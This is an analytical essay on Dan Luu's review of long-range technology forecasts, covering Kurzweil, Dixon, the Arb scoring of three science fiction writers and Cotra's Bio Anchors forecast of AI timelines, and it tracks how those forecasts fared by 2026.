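Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up twice, first by turning an accuracy of perhaps 3% into 12%, and then by combining "true" with "weakly true" and "false" with "weakly false" before comparing them. The first charge is partly right, because Karnofsky does describe pooled grades as if they were predictions, but the 12% doesn't appear in his article. He says instead that 52% of the predictions for 2019 were flatly "false". That mistake makes Kurzweil's record look worse, since only 30% of the predictions round to "false" by Luu's method.

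The second charge is weaker. Karnofsky merges the grades at each end of the scale, and he reports plainly that for 2019 the unfavourable grades outnumbered the favourable ones by almost three to one. His conclusion is generous, because a forecaster who does that badly over twenty years can be "fine" only if the predictions were very hard. Karnofsky admits that he has no quantitative benchmark for difficulty and is making a judgement call.

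Luu and Karnofsky have a similar disagreement about three science fiction writers. Karnofsky had asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to find and score the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories, not for being right. Arb sorted the predictions into "unambiguously right", "unambiguously wrong" and "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky left the last group out of his percentages, and Luu objects that near misses should count as misses.

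| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the middle group | Right, counting the middle group as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The last column is harsher than Luu's rule, because he would exclude ambiguous predictions and count near misses as wrong. Even so, each writer loses less than ten percentage points, and Luu accepts that all three score well above the futurists he graded himself.

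Luu objects more strongly to what Arb counted as a prediction. One passage scored "unambiguously right" is a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport, and it would be just as right if they had had no such effect. Another says only that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

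In the comments on Karnofsky's article, Arb's data collector largely conceded the point about vagueness, agreeing that most of the entries were extremely far from questions with a clear answer. Arb had offered to pay for corrections, and readers found some. Heinlein had predicted that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb had marked this right, apparently because autopilots exist. One reader thought it was a complete miss, and after he objected, the data collector changed the grade to ambiguous and offered him $10. Luu credits Arb for the bounty and for checking its raters' work, as safeguards that Armstrong's panels lacked.

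Jonny Spicer later tried to reproduce part of the scoring with language models in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. On one article by Asimov, the model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found. The sample is small, and the scores agree partly because Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's.

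## What Luu concluded about extending trends

Luu thinks Kurzweil's predictions failed so often because he relied on the law of accelerating returns and expected exponential growth in almost every field. He also accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up", or reading the evidence in whichever way makes growth look faster. Luu's two main examples are life expectancy and computer chips.

### Life expectancy and computer chips

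In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year", and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Life expectancy would then rise faster than people aged, so it would have no limit. According to Luu, it was actually rising by 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.1 in longer-lived groups and 0.3 worldwide. He adds that the worldwide gain came mostly from reducing causes of early death, so it is little evidence of how much the longest lifespans can increase.

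The starting figure matters because an annual gain of 0.5 years in life expectancy only has to double to reach one year per year, while a gain of 0.2 has to grow fivefold. Luu also points out that a plain chart of life expectancy since 1950, even one that ends in 2001, shows roughly steady or slowing growth. By 2016, 15 years after the original forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date for unlimited life expectancy by 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

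This example is good evidence of rounding up, but weaker evidence against extending trends. Someone who had simply extended the line from 1950 would have predicted slow gains and been much more accurate than Kurzweil, who was counting on revolutions in genetics and drug design.

Computing is a better test because Kurzweil did have a long run of data. He plotted it on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line and an upward bend means the growth rate is rising. According to Luu, he combined points from the era of silicon chips with one much older point and drew what looks like a cubic curve through them. A cubic usually rises or falls steeply beyond the data, and this one rose because the old point was far below the rest.

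Luu recalls that when Kurzweil was predicting accelerating growth, chipmakers were briefly beating the industry's own roadmap, so progress did look faster than exponential. But engineers didn't expect that to last. They also expected the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that a transistor's power use shrinks along with its size, which had allowed each generation of chips to run faster without overheating. Luu says undergraduates were learning this at the time. He is relying on his memory, but processor clock speeds did stop climbing quickly in the mid-2000s, which supports his account.

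Small errors in a growth rate become large ones over a long forecast. Computing power grows about 10,000-fold in 20 years if it doubles every 18 months, but only about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 24 months. A forecaster who mistakes one doubling time for the other is off by a factor of ten.

Two predictions on the Wikipedia list come almost directly from Kurzweil's computing curve, though Luu graded neither. The first was that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009. Graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars had reached that peak speed by 2008, and Luu concedes that the prediction was "technically true".

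The second was that $4,000 in 1999 money would buy 20 quadrillion calculations per second in 2019. That was about $6,100 in 2019 money, enough for five Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Each card could do about 13 trillion standard calculations per second, so together they fell short of the target by a factor of about 300. Each could do about 110 trillion operations per second in the less precise arithmetic used for neural networks, but five cards still fell short by a factor of more than 30.

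Together, the two predictions implied that a dollar would buy about 5,000 times as much computing in 2019 as in 2009, a doubling every ten months. The curve was accurate ten years out but far off at twenty. Luu didn't grade the second prediction, so he left out some of the best evidence for his own argument.

### Cheap phone lines

Correctly predicting a price trend may not be enough to predict what people will do. In *Futurewise* (1998), the futurist Patrick Dixon predicted that most households in wealthy nations would have several phone numbers by 2005, and that executives would have far more lines at home than they then had at work. Luu says Dixon was roughly right about the falling cost of phone lines. But few people wanted many lines at home, and Dixon should have doubted that they would, because he also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread even faster than they did.

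Dixon also thought calls would become so cheap that phone companies would stop recording their time and distance, since keeping the records would cost more than the calls. Luu answers that a record of who called whom takes up very little data, and that people make a limited number of calls. Dixon's own forecasts of cheap computer storage implied that the records would cost almost nothing, so he had extended two trends without checking whether they were consistent.

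### How the other forecasters did

Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list and added a few people he remembered as good forecasters. These are the ones with usable scores:

| Forecaster | Score | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997), mostly about 2020 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 4 of 59 (7%) | The Wikipedia list, mostly about 2009 and 2019 |
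| Patrick Dixon | 8 of 79 (10%) | The opening of *Futurewise*, with many dates before 2010 |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 4.5 of 9 (50%) | A 2004 essay, mostly looking 5 to 10 years ahead |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 of 23 (100%) | Caplan's own tally of his settled bets |

Some of these figures are weak evidence. Luu says Kaku's 3% would be 6% if he gave full credit for a prediction that got half, so Kaku must have scored half a point out of about 17. Caplan's perfect record comes from taking the safe side of bets against people with extreme views, and Luu notes that one can't predict a big change this way until it is nearly certain. Caplan was also lucky at least once. He had bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and Britain left later that month.

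Luu was most impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, which became public through the legal case against the company. In them, Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other executives foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. The memos lack clear dates, so Luu doesn't score them, but he thinks their general picture was about as accurate as Yegge's and much more ambitious.

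Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject in depth, including how its parts affect one another, and study their own mistakes. Yegge, for instance, thought readers had been too generous when they scored his predictions. Poor forecasters apply one or two big ideas to everything, with what Luu calls a "cocktail party" understanding of each subject. Luu doesn't dismiss trends, which Yegge used to find his predictions, but Yegge knew the technology industry well enough to judge which ones would last. Luu also doesn't think knowledge guarantees success. Steve Ballmer had Microsoft's information but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

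Luu found similar conclusions in *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which he avoided reading until his own essay was almost finished. Tetlock's best forecasters usually weren't experts in what they were predicting, but they dug into the details, thought in probabilities and did better than people with one big idea. Tetlock also found that expert predictions about politics and economics were little better than chance after five years. Luu's best forecasters seem to have been accurate further ahead, partly, he thinks, because they had an easier task. It was much easier to guess in 1980 that computers would keep getting smaller and faster than to predict the Arab Spring. That is a large concession to people who extend trends, because it means some trends are among the few things anyone can forecast decades ahead.

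### How strong the comparison is

The comparison supports Luu's conclusion but doesn't prove it. He admits that choosing the successful forecasters from memory could introduce "quite a few potential biases". He looked for people who had been right and asked what they had in common, but he didn't count how many equally knowledgeable people had been wrong. He doubts that Yegge was just lucky, because Yegge kept making good predictions after Luu first noticed him.

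The forecasters also faced different tasks. Yegge mostly predicted moderate changes in his own industry within ten years, while much of Kurzweil's list covers all of society twenty years ahead. Luu replies that futurists don't get anywhere near 50% of their short-range predictions right either. Dixon's many failed predictions for 2005 and earlier support this, but Luu doesn't score short-range and long-range predictions separately.

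The scores also don't show that Dixon's more cautious way of extending trends worked better than Kurzweil's. Dixon scored 10% and Kurzweil 7%, but Kurzweil scores 11% under Luu's alternative count of 7 out of 62. Luu gave Dixon credit for some predictions that came true for the wrong reasons. For example, Dixon's prediction that digital cameras would match film by 2020 was correct as written, but he had badly underestimated the trend, since they had matched film long before.

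### The Bio Anchors forecast

Luu wanted to know whether today's long-range forecasters, especially those who study AI, have better methods than earlier futurists. His main example is "Bio Anchors", a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. One was based on the human brain, and another on all the animal brains in the history of evolution. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on it and how much more efficiently programmers would use it. The forecast date is when the available computing reaches the amount required. Karnofsky summarized the result as a chance of more than 10% of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and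 about 80% by 2100.

Luu objects that the result depends heavily on future hardware prices, and that Cotra, who isn't a semiconductor specialist, took her estimate "from thin air". The model gives a 34% chance by 2100 if hardware stops improving, and 88% if computing is free and unlimited. Luu thinks 34% is too high and 88% too low. He would trust an honest guess of 80% more than the same figure from a model, because the model makes the guess look better supported than it is.

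In his original version, Luu also misread some figures from a critique by the blogger nostalgebraist. He thought that going from a 144-fold improvement in hardware to an 864-fold one raised the probability from 34% to 52%, which would have been absurd because a sixfold difference is tiny in a model that spans about twenty powers of ten. A LessWrong commenter, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, pointed out that the 34% was for no improvement at all. The 18-point rise therefore came from an improvement of almost three powers of ten, and another four powers of ten raised the probability to 78%. Each power of ten added about six points, which is how such a model should behave.

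The commenter also disputed that hardware prices drive the forecast. He argued that even an enormous uncertainty of seven powers of ten has little effect on the probabilities for the next 10 or 20 years. Physics limits how good hardware can get, and ordinary progress makes the lowest estimates unlikely. Luu corrected the essay and called the mistake "fairly major", though he said it didn't change his conclusion. His complaint about unsupported inputs still holds, but the correction removed his evidence that the model behaved absurdly.

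When Linch (2022) shared Luu's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Dan Luu*, Zach Stein-Perlman replied that bad forecasts in the past should barely affect anyone's opinion of a careful analysis like Cotra's Bio Anchors report. A reader who knows the subject can judge the analysis directly. This is a sound objection to dismissing Bio Anchors because Kurzweil was wrong, but Luu also criticized the report's contents, and Stein-Perlman said he hadn't read Luu's essay.

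David Johnston, another commenter there, defended stating probabilities without deep knowledge. He argued that spreading them evenly over the possibilities is a reasonable way to express ignorance, and that Tetlock's results suggest it is hard to beat over ten years or more. Karnofsky defended the report itself more modestly in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He accepted most of the specific criticisms but argued that the method is still useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

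### What happened to the forecast

By February 2026, Cotra's middle estimate looked about twenty years too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to the estimate of how quickly AI algorithms would improve. Cotra's projections of spending and hardware prices were close. But she and Tom Davidson, who revised the model in 2023, expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

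In total, they had expected the effective computing power available for training AI to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave a date of 2030.

Luu was right that one poorly researched number could spoil Cotra's forecast, but he picked out hardware prices, which she got nearly right by extending a trend. He also compared her work to that of futurists who were too optimistic about progress, but her forecast was too cautious. Although Alexander says the date of 2030 fits what people in the field now expect, it can't count as a success for the model until it is checked against what happens.

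*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra made more than one bad estimate. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by about a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel out, but not when a guess is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. More than 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolution estimate came from nematode worms, whose brains have no obvious relevance to how much computing an AI needs. Alexander anticipates this objection, replying that the extreme estimates roughly cancel out and that using only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes the predicted date. This supports the date, but it also suggests that the other estimates added little.

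### Predictions that came true late

Several of Kurzweil's failed predictions have since come true in part. He expected cars to drive themselves on highways by 2009, guided by sensors in the roads, and computers to do most of the driving by 2019. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they started on city streets and rely on their own sensors, and people still do most of the driving. Phones and earphones can translate spoken conversations between many languages, which he had predicted for the early 2000s. He also wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have deep relationships with automated personalities. Many people now do, mostly by typing to chatbots on their phones, without the virtual reality he imagined.

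Art has changed the most since Luu rejected Kurzweil's prediction about it in 2022. Image generators spread widely that year. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 essay on a critic of the AI industry, Luu says that people now make a lot of AI-generated footage and that it is disrupting the cheaper end of video production.

These successes give some support to the view that Kurzweil is right but early. All of them depend on neural networks and cheap computing, which he predicted would be important. But they came between a few years and two decades late, so adding a fixed delay would not correct his other dates. He also predicted that by 2019 carbon nanotubes would be the main material for computer chips and virtual touch would be fully convincing, and neither has happened.

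In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his best-known dates. He still expects AI to reach human level by 2029, as he did in 1999, and he expects the singularity, when people merge with vastly more powerful machines, by 2045. The 2029 date once looked extreme, but by early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, most estimates for human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If he turns out to be right, it will be a much bolder success than any prediction Luu marked correct, and he will have made it by extending the trend in computing.

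In the 2026 essay, Luu is as critical of Kurzweil as before. He compares Kurzweil to Zitron, who keeps predicting that AI progress will stop, and says both use numbers to make weak reasoning look solid. He also wrongly claims that Kurzweil's accuracy was 7% on "the exact predictions he allegedly got 86% right"; the two figures come from different sets of predictions. Luu calls his own position on AI "extremely boring" because it is only that people who call something impossible while it is already happening are probably wrong. He extends one trend himself, predicting "based on historical patterns" that AI video will move into more expensive productions.
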